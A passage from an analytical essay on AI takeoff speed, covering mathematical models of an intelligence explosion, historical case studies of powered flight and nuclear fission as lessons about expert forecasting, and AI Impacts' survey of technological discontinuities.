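A commenter on the post applies Christiano's reasoning to it, predicting that somebody will run an inefficient form of the method in a large data centre before anyone finds the efficient form. The commenter expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming card can train a superintelligence. Developers could also combine an immature version with LLMs, or train it on human text, so that its gains would add to existing progress. Even in chess and Go, programs took many years to pass through the human range. The commenter estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computing power to reach strongly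 superhuman play as to reach skilled play.

Byrnes had asked what could hold such a system back, since not every ingredient can be the bottleneck. The commenter answered that inefficiency could, because an early version might need a thousand times as much computing as a human brain does over a lifetime, and closing that gap would take a while. Another reader of *Foom & Doom 1* suggested that LLMs may mainly lack an equivalent of the regions beneath the cortex, which developers could add to existing models. A third complained that the controversial claims rest on Byrnes's intuition.

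Much of the argument depends on his guess about cost. If the first working version needs a data centre, only a few organisations can build it, and they will need investors, who will want to see results. Christiano's reasoning would then apply again.

The case for a jump also depends on how new the method has to be. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists the main advances that led to current LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer design in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Developers added the last two to existing kinds of models. Another discovery of that size would probably speed up the existing trend, but Byrnes's argument requires one that replaces the older methods too.

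He also expected LLMs to remain research aids, like search engines, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that nobody had solved despite a large prize. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. That weakens his claim that LLMs have limited potential, but an algorithm that needs less compute could still exist.

### AI that improves AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. AI Impacts replied in its catalogue that feedback loops are common but very rarely go fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. It said it would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models predicted very fast growth. Researchers have since built several quantitative models of this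 feedback loop.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that many of them use. Let *A* be some measure of how capable AI is. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

The left side is the rate of progress, *k* is a constant, and *r* sets how strongly the rate depends on the level already reached. Each doubling of *A* takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones go as follows:

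| *r* | Kind of growth | Length of successive doublings, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | steady (linear) | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| 0.5 | accelerating, but slower than exponential | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 |
| 1 | exponential | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | explosive (hyperbolic) | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |

In the last row, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. The equation would eventually fail, but it might first hold over a very large range of abilities.

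Even explosive growth of this kind is continuous, but outsiders' information would go out of date very quickly. With *r* at 2 and a starting level of 1, *A* reaches 4 after 18 months and 24 after 23 months. At month 23, outsiders with five-month-old information would think AI was at a sixth of its real level.

The value of *r* depends on two opposing effects. Ord takes them from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones:

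d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *δ* is researchers' productivity and *L* is the amount of research labour. Doubling the labour usually produces less than double the output, because people duplicate each other's work. The parameter *λ* (at most 1) captures this. New ideas also get harder to find, and *β* measures how quickly. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on *A* is below 1 and progress gradually slows.

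If AI does the research, however, better software also means more workers. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and his colleagues model AI that does research as well as people do, and let *A* stand for how efficiently it uses computing power. The same computers can then run more artificial researchers as *A* rises, so *L* is proportional to *A*, and

*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

With computing power held fixed, growth is explosive if *λ* is larger than *β*, meaning that the gain from extra workers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.5, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If the values are swapped, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. Fairly small differences in these two quantities, which are hard to measure, therefore determine whether growth explodes or slows down.

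Ord points out that the equation leaves out the time each round of the loop takes. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if this time shrinks towards zero. If every round took at least a month, at most twelve would fit into a year, however large each improvement was. He also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without ever becoming infinite, for example when progress is proportional to *A* log *A*.

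### How strong the feedback is

Davidson's earlier model, from 2023, produced a continuous but very fast takeoff. In its central scenario, AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and is far beyond human ability within another year. Most changes to the model's inputs moved the dates but left the acceleration in place. The acceleration disappeared if extra researchers added very little, or if work that AI could not do slowed everything else down.

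*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. The classic one, in which AI designs better AI software, needs no new factories, so it could speed up first. But software research needs computing power for experiments and data for training, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that limits on either may slow this loop.

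*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to measure how well research labour can substitute for computing power. In the baseline version of its model, labour was a good substitute, so progress could accelerate without more chips. In an alternative version that accounted for the growing cost of experiments on the largest models, the two were strong complements, so extra labour was of little use without extra computing power. The two versions support opposite forecasts, and the choice between them depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

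The equation also counts researchers as if they were interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. It replaces the single measure with two, the share of research tasks that AI can do and how efficiently it does them.

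Automating research can speed it up sharply once few tasks are left for humans. Suppose that the tasks are done one after another and that AI completes the automated ones instantly. Automating half of them then doubles the speed of research, automating 90% multiplies it by 10, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. If the automated share rose steadily, research would speed up modestly for years and then enormously. But a single task that is hard to automate could hold research back for a long time.

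Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress can keep accelerating without any growth in computing power or human labour only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Since the launch of coding agents, the productivity gain per point has been around 9% and rising. They describe this as a rough calculation with vast uncertainty, and do not rule out that AI will soon pass the threshold. They also reject Good's inference that an intelligence explosion must follow once machines can do all the research, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines improve.

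So theory can show which quantities matter, but not how large they are, whether a much simpler algorithm exists, or how long a weaker version of it would be visible before a stronger one appeared. To estimate the feedback better, Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the laboratories, how research spending is split among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Outsiders mostly have to guess at these figures, which the laboratories could measure.

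## Powered flight and nuclear energy: who expected them, and when

Yudkowsky supports his argument about knowledge mainly with two cases, the aeroplane and the nuclear reactor. He says that in both cases, two or three years before the inventors succeeded, even they thought success was far off. The evidence is a handful of famous remarks, and people who repeat them rarely mention who recorded them, when, or what the speaker was talking about.

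### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

In November 1908 the Aéro-Club de France gave Wilbur Wright a gold medal. In his acceptance speech, which Great Aviation Quotes reprints, he said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years, and that the mistake had put him off making predictions ever since. He told the story as a modest joke, seven years after the event, when he was the most celebrated aviator in the world.

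Two other versions of the prediction exist. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes an account in which Wilbur remembered predicting that men would fly some day, but that it would "not be within our lifetime". Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years. Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so fifty years and a lifetime are roughly the same prediction, and the thousand years looks like a later exaggeration. All three versions date from after the brothers had flown.

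The gloom was probably real, and it came from disappointing glider trials. In May 1900, according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, Wilbur had described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". But the glider that the brothers took to North Carolina in the summer of 1901 produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, and they suspected that the published figures they had relied on were wrong. Octave Chanute, a Chicago engineer who corresponded with most of the world's serious experimenters, watched the trials and assured them that nobody had ever done better. The brothers still went home thinking they had failed.

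That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift of model wings themselves. Their next glider, in 1902, flew well and turned under control, and in March 1903 they applied for a patent. On 7 October 1903 the best-funded flying machine in America, built by Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River. In a letter published in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1903), Wilbur wrote that it was now "our turn to throw" and wondered how lucky the brothers would be.

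Wilbur's pessimism therefore came 28 months before the first flight, and for at least the last year before it the brothers thought they had a good chance. His remark shows that the best-informed person in a field can be badly wrong about the next two years, which Yudkowsky's argument requires, but it doesn't show that success surprised the Wrights when it came. Outsiders could not have used the fifty-year remark to learn what the Wrights expected, because Wilbur made it privately to his brother.

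### What other people expected

In September 1901, a few weeks after the disappointing trials, Wilbur lectured to engineers in Chicago. In his introduction, which is printed with the lecture, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Chanute said that steam engines now weighed only 10 pounds per horsepower, and petrol engines 12½ to 15, which gave "some hope" that people would eventually fly for limited purposes. He thought the main unsolved problem was stability. This was a very good summary, because the engine the Wrights used in 1903 weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower. Engines were therefore already light enough in 1901, and the brothers mostly added a way of controlling the machine.

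In the same month the astronomer Simon Newcomb, one of the most respected scientists in America, published a much gloomier article, *Is the Airship Coming?*, in *McClure's Magazine*. He argued that small flying machines have the advantage, because a machine twice as long, wide and high as another weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area. He concluded that the first successful one would be made by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect. Carrying a man, he wrote, would require some new metal or some new force.

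The geometry is correct, but the argument leaves out speed. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a machine twice the size, weighing eight times as much, can stay up if it flies about 41% faster (√2 times as fast). Newcomb also imagined the wing as a single stiff sheet of metal, 20 metres on each side. The Wrights' wings had about an eighth of that area and were made of cloth stretched over wooden frames and braced with wire, so they didn't need the metal he had in mind.

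Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, published after aeroplanes had become common, includes a better-known passage from Newcomb. In it, he said that no combination of *known* substances, machines and forces could make a practicable machine for flying *long distances*. That claim is narrower than the magazine's introduction to it, which said he had branded the flying machine a "mechanical absurdity". In October 1903, according to Today in Science History, he thought it quite likely that the twentieth century would discover natural forces that could carry people between continents faster than a bird. He was wrong about what known materials could do, but he did not think flight was impossible.

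Newcomb was also ignoring public evidence. In May 1896, one of Langley's unmanned steam-powered models flew for a minute and a half and covered more than half a mile. Five years later, Newcomb wrote that a first flying machine could carry nothing larger than an insect, though Langley's model was itself far larger than that. Otto Lilienthal had made some two thousand glides in Germany before he died in a crash in 1896, and Chanute had published a history of flying machines and tested his own gliders. Experimenters were also in touch across borders. Ferdinand Ferber, a French army captain, began writing to Chanute in 1901 after reading a short article by Wilbur in a German ballooning magazine, according to Dayton History Books.

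Someone who considered the gliders, the engines and Langley's models together could reasonably have said in 1901 that flight might come within ten years or so. Chanute came close to saying so but gave no date. The evidence gave no reason to expect flight in 1903 rather than 1910, or to expect the Wright brothers, two bicycle makers from Ohio, to achieve it.

If anyone looked likely to fly, it was Langley. The US Army had given him $50,000, while the Wrights spent about $1,000 of their own money. When his full-sized machine crashed, *The New York Times* took the crash as a verdict on the whole field. Two days later, and 69 days before the Wrights flew, it ran an editorial that put flight one million to ten million years away. IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly for a Million Years* gives the editorial's reasoning: evolution might need a thousand years to make a good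 flier from a bird with rudimentary wings, and ten thousand if it started with no wings. The calculation was mockery, not an expert forecast.

### The flights that almost nobody believed

On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers made four flights at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, the longest covering 852 feet in 59 seconds. In 1904 they moved to a cow pasture beside a tramline outside Dayton, Ohio, where they flew a complete circle on 20 September. On 5 October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles in 38 minutes and landed only because he ran out of fuel. In under two years, their flight times had grown from seconds to minutes to more than half an hour. To the Wrights this was fast but unbroken progress, while most newspaper readers had no idea that anyone could fly.

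Fred Kelly, the Wrights' authorised biographer, attributed this to disbelief. In *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown*, Kelly reports that the brothers invited the Dayton and Cincinnati papers to watch a flight in the spring of 1904, and about a dozen reporters came. The engine malfunctioned and the machine travelled about sixty feet. One or two reporters returned the next day, but none came after that. A former city editor in Dayton told Kelly that tram passengers used to call at the office to ask why the flights weren't in the paper. "We just didn't believe it," he said. A magazine for beekeepers carried early reports of the flights because its publisher, A. I. Root, was curious and went to see them. Root sent an eyewitness account to *Scientific American*, which did not use it. Kelly, then a young reporter eleven miles away, admits that he also saw an item about the flights and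 dismissed it.

Wilbur's letters show that the Wrights were secretive, though Kelly denies it. In October 1904 Wilbur wrote to Chanute that they had decided to keep the experiments "strictly secret for the present" and were uneasy because word was spreading through the neighbourhood. A year later he told Chanute that they had never meant to show the machine before someone had agreed to buy it. Chanute replied (1905) that it was a "perfect marvel" that the flights had stayed out of the newspapers, and advised them to accept publicity about what the machine could do but keep its construction secret.

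Both explanations are partly right, but they apply to different periods. In early 1904 the Wright brothers invited the press, which lost interest. From that autumn they wanted secrecy, and they got it even though hundreds of people saw them fly, because hardly anyone believed the witnesses. American Heritage notes that they stopped flying after October 1905 and did not resume until 1908. Their own secrecy became effective only during that break, because doubters had no flights to go and see.

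On 13 January 1906, *Scientific American* published "The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances", which doubted the Wrights' reported flights. The editors asked whether such sensational experiments could really have escaped the American reporter, who "comes down the chimney when the door is locked in his face". The date comes from the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wright Brothers Bibliography*; Van Hare (2016), in *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance*, quotes the article at length but misdates it to January 1905, before the flights it discusses.

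Constantin later made the same argument about secret AI projects, that seeing no sign of something is evidence against it. The logic is sound if reporters would very probably have exposed a real flying machine. But the local reporters were silent because they had assumed the story was false, and readers then took their silence as evidence that it was. Kelly describes railway passengers reasoning the same way about a machine they could see from the window. When everyone assumes someone else has checked, silence from many newspapers is only slightly stronger evidence than silence from one.

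Scientific American's editors eventually sent eleven questions to the 17 people whom the Wrights had named as witnesses, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. They published the replies twelve weeks after their sceptical article. This settled the question, though the editors could have settled it two years earlier by taking a tram ride. The magazine's *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906) presents the brothers' own statement that they had solved "the problem of the century".

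*Recent Experiments of the Brothers Wright* (1906) records that British specialists heard a letter from the Wrights read aloud at their society's meeting in December 1905. In Paris that month, an American member of the Aéro-Club presented a detailed report from a relative who had interviewed witnesses in Dayton. Kelly says nearly everyone at the club remained sceptical, partly because several members hoped France would be first.

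The French also underestimated the Wrights' lead. In January 1908 Wilbur wrote to Chanute that three leading figures in French aviation had predicted that France would surpass the Wrights within three months, and that two years had passed since. Wilbur himself predicted that rivals would need at least five years to solve the problem independently, though he later told the Aéro-Club that he avoided predictions. In a second letter that month, he explained that people had expected the brothers to lose their lead almost at once because they assumed that "what one can do, others can do".

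Less than two weeks after the first letter, Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris, which the Wrights had done in 1904. In September 1908 Léon Delagrange set a French record of just under 30 minutes, a time the Wrights had passed in October 1905. By these measures the brothers' lead was a little over three years, so if the five years was an estimate of that lead, each side was wrong in its own favour.

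Acceptance came in 1908. After reporters saw flights at Kitty Hawk in May, *Scientific American* declared there could be "no further doubt", according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. In August Wilbur began flying in public near Le Mans. The memoir *Wilbur Wright* is by a visitor who went there to see for himself what he had doubted until then. Van Hare quotes Delagrange's reaction, "We are beaten." On 21 September Wilbur stayed in the air for more than an hour and a half.

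| Date | The Wrights | Other experts | Press and public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1901 | Wilbur has just despaired of flight in his lifetime | Chanute has "some hope"; Newcomb wants a new metal or force | Little interest |
| October 1903 | Ready to try, unsure of their luck | Newcomb still doubtful; Langley has failed once and is preparing to try again | *The New York Times* jokes about millions of years |
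| October 1905 | Have flown 24 miles and want a buyer | Chanute knows and is delighted; the War Department is uninterested | Dayton papers print almost nothing |
| January 1906 | Have stopped flying to protect the invention | Most of the Aéro-Club is sceptical; some expect to catch up in months | *Scientific American* disbelieves, then changes its mind by April |
| August 1908 | Fly in public | French aviators concede | General acceptance |

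### From moonshine to a chain reaction

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine", and *The Times* reported it the next morning. Rutherford was discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms, and he was right about that process. A proton that hit a nucleus could release more energy than it had carried, but nearly all of them missed, so the process used far more energy than it produced. He may have been less sure than he sounded, because the historian John Jenkin notes that he privately advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject.

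Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read the report and was annoyed that an expert had called something impossible. By his later account, he was crossing a street in Bloomsbury when he saw a way around the difficulty. Neutrons, discovered the year before, carry no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction would set off two more, and the energy released would multiply. He applied for patents on the idea in 1934 and arranged for the British Admiralty to keep one of them secret.

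Szilard did not know which element would work, and he spent years testing the wrong ones. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that there no longer seemed any point in keeping the patent secret. Two days earlier, in Berlin, the chemist Otto Hahn had written to his former colleague Lise Meitner about a result he couldn't explain. He and Fritz Strassmann had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element with a nucleus little more than half as heavy. Over Christmas, Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split, the process known as fission. When Szilard heard about it in January, he cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

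This is a much better example for Yudkowsky than Rutherford's remark. Szilard had been looking for a chain reaction for five years, wanted to believe in it and had no reputation for caution, yet he was giving up the same week that other people discovered what he was missing. Several laboratories already had evidence that uranium could be split, but they hadn't recognised it. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 and had mistaken the fragments for new heavy elements. A German chemist, Ida Noddack, suggested that same year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone took her seriously.

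### Fermi's ten per cent

Yudkowsky writes that in 1939 Fermi expressed 90% confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The source is Szilard's reminiscences. In early 1939, Szilard asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to raise the matter with Fermi, whose first answer was "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to see him together, Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons, in which case a chain reaction might be possible. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

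Fermi thus gave a 10% chance to something uncertain, within weeks of first hearing about fission and before anybody had measured the neutrons. Calling this 90% confidence in impossibility is arithmetically close but misleading, because "impossible" suggests that he had settled the question, when in fact he started measuring at once. By March, teams in New York and Paris had found that fission does release neutrons, and from then on he was working towards a reactor. The outcome also doesn't show that 10% was a bad estimate, since a good forecaster who gives 10% to ten different things should expect one of them to happen. The remark that net power from fission was fifty years off, which Yudkowsky dates to 1940, shouldn't count as evidence, because he says he didn't keep the citation.

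Insiders' forecasts became rather good once the work was under way. Fermi's team built a series of test piles out of graphite and uranium, and used each one to calculate how many new neutrons every neutron would produce in a very large pile of the same design. The figure rose from 0.87 in September 1941 to just above 1, the level needed for a chain reaction, by the summer of 1942. As the physicists built the full-sized pile in a squash court at the University of Chicago, they counted neutrons every few layers and extrapolated to the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. On the night of 1 December they finished the 57th layer and knew that the pile would work when they withdrew the control rods, which it did the next afternoon.

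Insiders could also be too optimistic. In July 1941 a British government committee, code-named MAUD, estimated that enough material for a first bomb might be ready by the end of 1943. The first test came about a year and a half after that date, in July 1945. Scientists at the test held a sweepstake on the size of the explosion, and most guessed far too low. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, bet on the equivalent of 300 tons of TNT. The explosion was close to 20,000 tons, more than sixty times his guess. The bomb's power per pound was among the largest jumps that AI Impacts has found in any technology, and even its designers could badly underestimate the explosion three weeks before the bomb's first use.

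### A silence that gave something away

There was little secrecy about fission in 1939. Physicists published about a hundred papers on it that year, and American newspapers discussed uranium bombs. *The New York Times* put atomic power from uranium on its front page in May 1940. A careful newspaper reader would have known that a vast new source of energy might be possible and that Germany was interested in it. Many physicists doubted that it would have any practical use during the war. Niels Bohr, who had brought the news of fission to America, thought that separating enough of the right kind of uranium would require turning the whole country into a factory. The United States later came fairly close to doing this, with some 125,000 people working on the Manhattan Project at its peak.

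Then American physicists agreed to hold back their papers. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to look for responses to a discovery about uranium that he had helped make in 1940. He found none, and no papers on fission by the leading American physicists. He concluded, correctly, that they had stopped publishing because they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so. Moscow did not depend on his deduction, because Soviet spies in Britain had already obtained the substance of the MAUD report.

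Flyorov could draw a conclusion from the missing papers because he knew how much the field normally published. He avoided the mistake that outsiders make in the five-step model, which is failing to notice that a laboratory has become more secretive. He could tell from the journals that the Americans were serious, but not how far they had got.

The German physicists reached the opposite conclusion. In the summer of 1945 Britain interned ten of them, including Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. The government released the transcripts in 1992. On the evening of 6 August the men heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had mentioned uranium. When told it hadn't, he said the bomb had nothing to do with atoms and suggested that some amateur in America had fooled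 the authorities. Hahn told him that if the Americans had a uranium bomb, the Germans were all "second-raters". Hahn had not thought such a bomb would be possible for another twenty years. The group believed the report only after hearing the nine o'clock news.

The Farm Hall recordings are the strongest evidence in either case because they captured what experts believed before they had time to revise their accounts. They also show how a finished project can look impossible to outsiders. The German scientists had assumed they were ahead, and on the evening they heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg talked as though a bomb might need about a ton of nearly pure uranium-235. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. An estimate that far off implied that nobody could have built one. About a week later, knowing that it could be done, he gave his colleagues a lecture with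 a much better estimate.

| Date | Those who worked on a chain reaction | Other physicists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1933 | Szilard thinks it conceivable | Rutherford calls atomic power moonshine | Reads Rutherford's view in the papers |
| December 1938 | Szilard is about to give up | Hahn and Strassmann have a result they can't explain | Knows nothing of it |
| Early 1939 | Fermi says 10%, then starts measuring | Divided; Bohr doubts that a bomb is practical | Newspapers discuss uranium bombs |
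| December 1942 | Fermi's team can predict when the pile will work | Flyorov infers a secret project; the Germans think they lead | Hears almost nothing |
| August 1945 | Have tested a bomb | At Farm Hall, disbelief | Learns of the bomb after Hiroshima |

### Three ways to be surprised

The surprises in these stories had at least three causes, each of which calls for a different remedy, but people use the stories as if they all described the same kind of blindness.

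Everyone was uncertain, including the builders. Uncertainty about flight was greatest in 1901 and had fallen a great deal by the end of 1902. In nuclear physics, it lasted until an experiment meant for something else revealed fission. More openness would not have helped during those periods, because nobody knew the answer. Outsiders could at most give early success a reasonable probability, as Chanute roughly did for flight and Fermi did for the chain reaction.

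General acceptance came four years and eight months after the first flight, mostly because the news spread slowly or was not believed. In January 1905, according to Dayton History Books, the Wrights wrote to their congressman that they had a flying machine "fitted for practical use". The War Department later told them that it would not act until a machine had actually flown with an operator, although theirs had been doing so for almost two years. A law requiring inventors to report to Washington would not have helped, because the Wrights did report and no official was willing to travel to Ohio to see the machine.

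News of fission spread much faster than news of the Wrights' flights. Bohr announced it at a conference in Washington on 26 January 1939, less than six weeks after the experiment, and several American laboratories confirmed it within days. Physicists already trusted Bohr and had the equipment to repeat the experiment, whereas the Wrights were unknown bicycle makers who worked in a field full of cranks, and nobody else had a machine like theirs.

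Deliberate secrecy explains the surprise at Hiroshima, two years and eight months after the Chicago pile. Even Harry Truman, as vice president, did not learn what the project was until he became president in April 1945. But the secrecy followed a period of open publication, so outsiders knew a bomb might be possible and lacked only the date and the knowledge that someone was spending two billion dollars on it. Secrecy of this kind hides progress well, but it is harder to hide the fact that the secrecy has begun.

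For AI, the second cause looks weakest for released products, because anyone can try a new model and see what it does. It could still matter for a result that few people can check. The third depends on how much the companies hold back. The first depends on whether the remaining steps to AGI are more like Fermi's piles, where each test showed how far there was to go, or like Szilard's search for the right element, and we cannot tell which from these histories.

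### Fusion, and the trouble with famous examples

Leading physicists were too optimistic about fusion, which releases energy by joining light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the physicist presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that somebody would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In January 1958 the British announced promising results from a machine called ZETA. Under questioning from reporters, Sir John Cockcroft, who directed the laboratory, said he was 90% certain that the neutrons it produced came from fusion. By May his staff had shown that the neutrons did not come from fusion.

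Bhabha's deadline passed in 1975. In December 2022 a fusion experiment at an American laser facility finally released more energy than the lasers had put into the fuel, about 3 megajoules compared with 2, but the lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the grid.

These forecasters were as well placed as anyone in the world to judge fusion's prospects, and they were too optimistic by decades. Fusion improved fairly steadily on many measures, but that did not tell them how much more improvement was needed. In fairness to fusion research, governments spent much less than the early plans assumed. But predicting when a technology will arrive partly means predicting how much people will spend on it, and the experts got that wrong too.

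Fusion is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument. He never claimed that experts always predict too late a date, and he describes something close to a field in which insiders can be wrong by decades in either direction. But fusion does undermine the lesson many readers take from the Wrights and Fermi, that when experts say "fifty years" we should expect the technology soon.

A more serious problem is how the examples were selected. People remember Wilbur's remark because he flew 28 months later. If he had given up and someone else had flown in 1912, nobody would have asked him about it. Suppose that for five out of fifty inventions, the leading builders said two years before success that it was decades away. A writer collecting striking stories would find those five, and each would seem to confirm that even the builders never see success coming, although they made this mistake only one time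 in ten. Forecasts that turn out about right attract less attention. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the decade was out, and NASA did it in 1969, but people rarely cite this as a lesson about prediction.

Newcomb saw this problem in 1901. He complained mainly about people who reason that since we have seen many wonders, nothing is impossible. His counterexamples were the geometers who spent two thousand years trying to square the circle before mathematicians proved it couldn't be done, and an expedition that Congress paid for to make rain in Texas with dynamite. He was right that remembered successes are a biased sample. But he reached the wrong conclusion about flight by applying this point to it, when he could have looked at Langley's models instead.

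The two cases show that certain kinds of surprise are possible. A working invention can go unbelieved for years, even when it is flown in front of witnesses beside a public tramline. A determined expert can give up in the very week of the breakthrough, as Szilard's letter to the Admiralty shows. A government can hide one of the largest industrial projects in history from most of the world, as Hiroshima showed. Anyone who thinks that AGI could not surprise informed people has to explain why none of this could happen again. But these cases were picked because they were surprising, so they cannot show how often such things happen. Estimating that requires starting from a list of technologies, counting the jumps, and asking how the list was made.

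## How often technologies have jumped ahead of trend

AI Impacts spent about five years making such a list. From 2015 its researchers asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for them, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. They collected around ninety suggestions and pursued the promising ones for which they could find data. By 2020 they had covered 21 areas of technology, from bridges to cotton gins, and 38 trends, because they often measured several things in one area. (Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the number as 37 at the start and 38 at the end.)

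For each new record, the researchers normally extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, using the average rate of progress between two earlier points as the slope. A jump is "large" if it was more than a hundred years ahead of trend, and "robust" if they judged that it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

AI Impacts found 88 jumps of more than ten years ahead of trend, 39 of them large. But most of the 88 were in trends too short or noisy to extrapolate reliably. Only 14 were both large and robust, and those 14 came from ten events.

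| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About 350 |
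| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. The data are rough. Grace would not be surprised if closer work changed one or two of the ten events, but she would be surprised if it added or removed more than three.

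### Why 32% is too high

People suggested these technologies because they seemed likely to have jumped, and the researchers chose among the suggestions partly for the same reason. AI Impacts therefore calls its rates a loose upper bound for similar trends. A smaller error could make the rates too low, because the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps.

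In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid a bias towards jumps by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had no reason to favour them. He read a little about each, and 12 of them, or 24%, seemed to have had a big discontinuity. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four in 50, or 8%.

Sempere's sample is better than AI Impacts', but his measurements are worse. He relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement, and the final step is a guess. An AI Impacts researcher replied in the comments that the group had already studied eight of the 50 and had found large, robust jumps in three. That suggests a figure well above 8%, but AI Impacts had picked those eight because they looked likely to show jumps. The researcher also pointed out that a category as broad as robotics contains many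 technologies, so it can easily include a jump even if jumps are rare in any one technology.

### Jumps that depend on the measure

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. Fat Man, the atomic bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki, released as much energy as 4,500 times its weight in TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 years under other ways of drawing the trend.

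Early atomic bombs show no sign of a leap in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it replaced, or $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. The comparison understates the cost of conventional bombs, because it counts only the TNT.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, as Christiano would expect. That is plausible, but people also cared about how much explosive power one bomber could deliver, which cost per ton leaves out. For anyone defending a city, the atomic bomb was a jump on that measure, whatever it cost. The B-29 bombers of the time could carry about ten tons each, so delivering 20,000 tons of TNT would have taken about two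 thousand flights.

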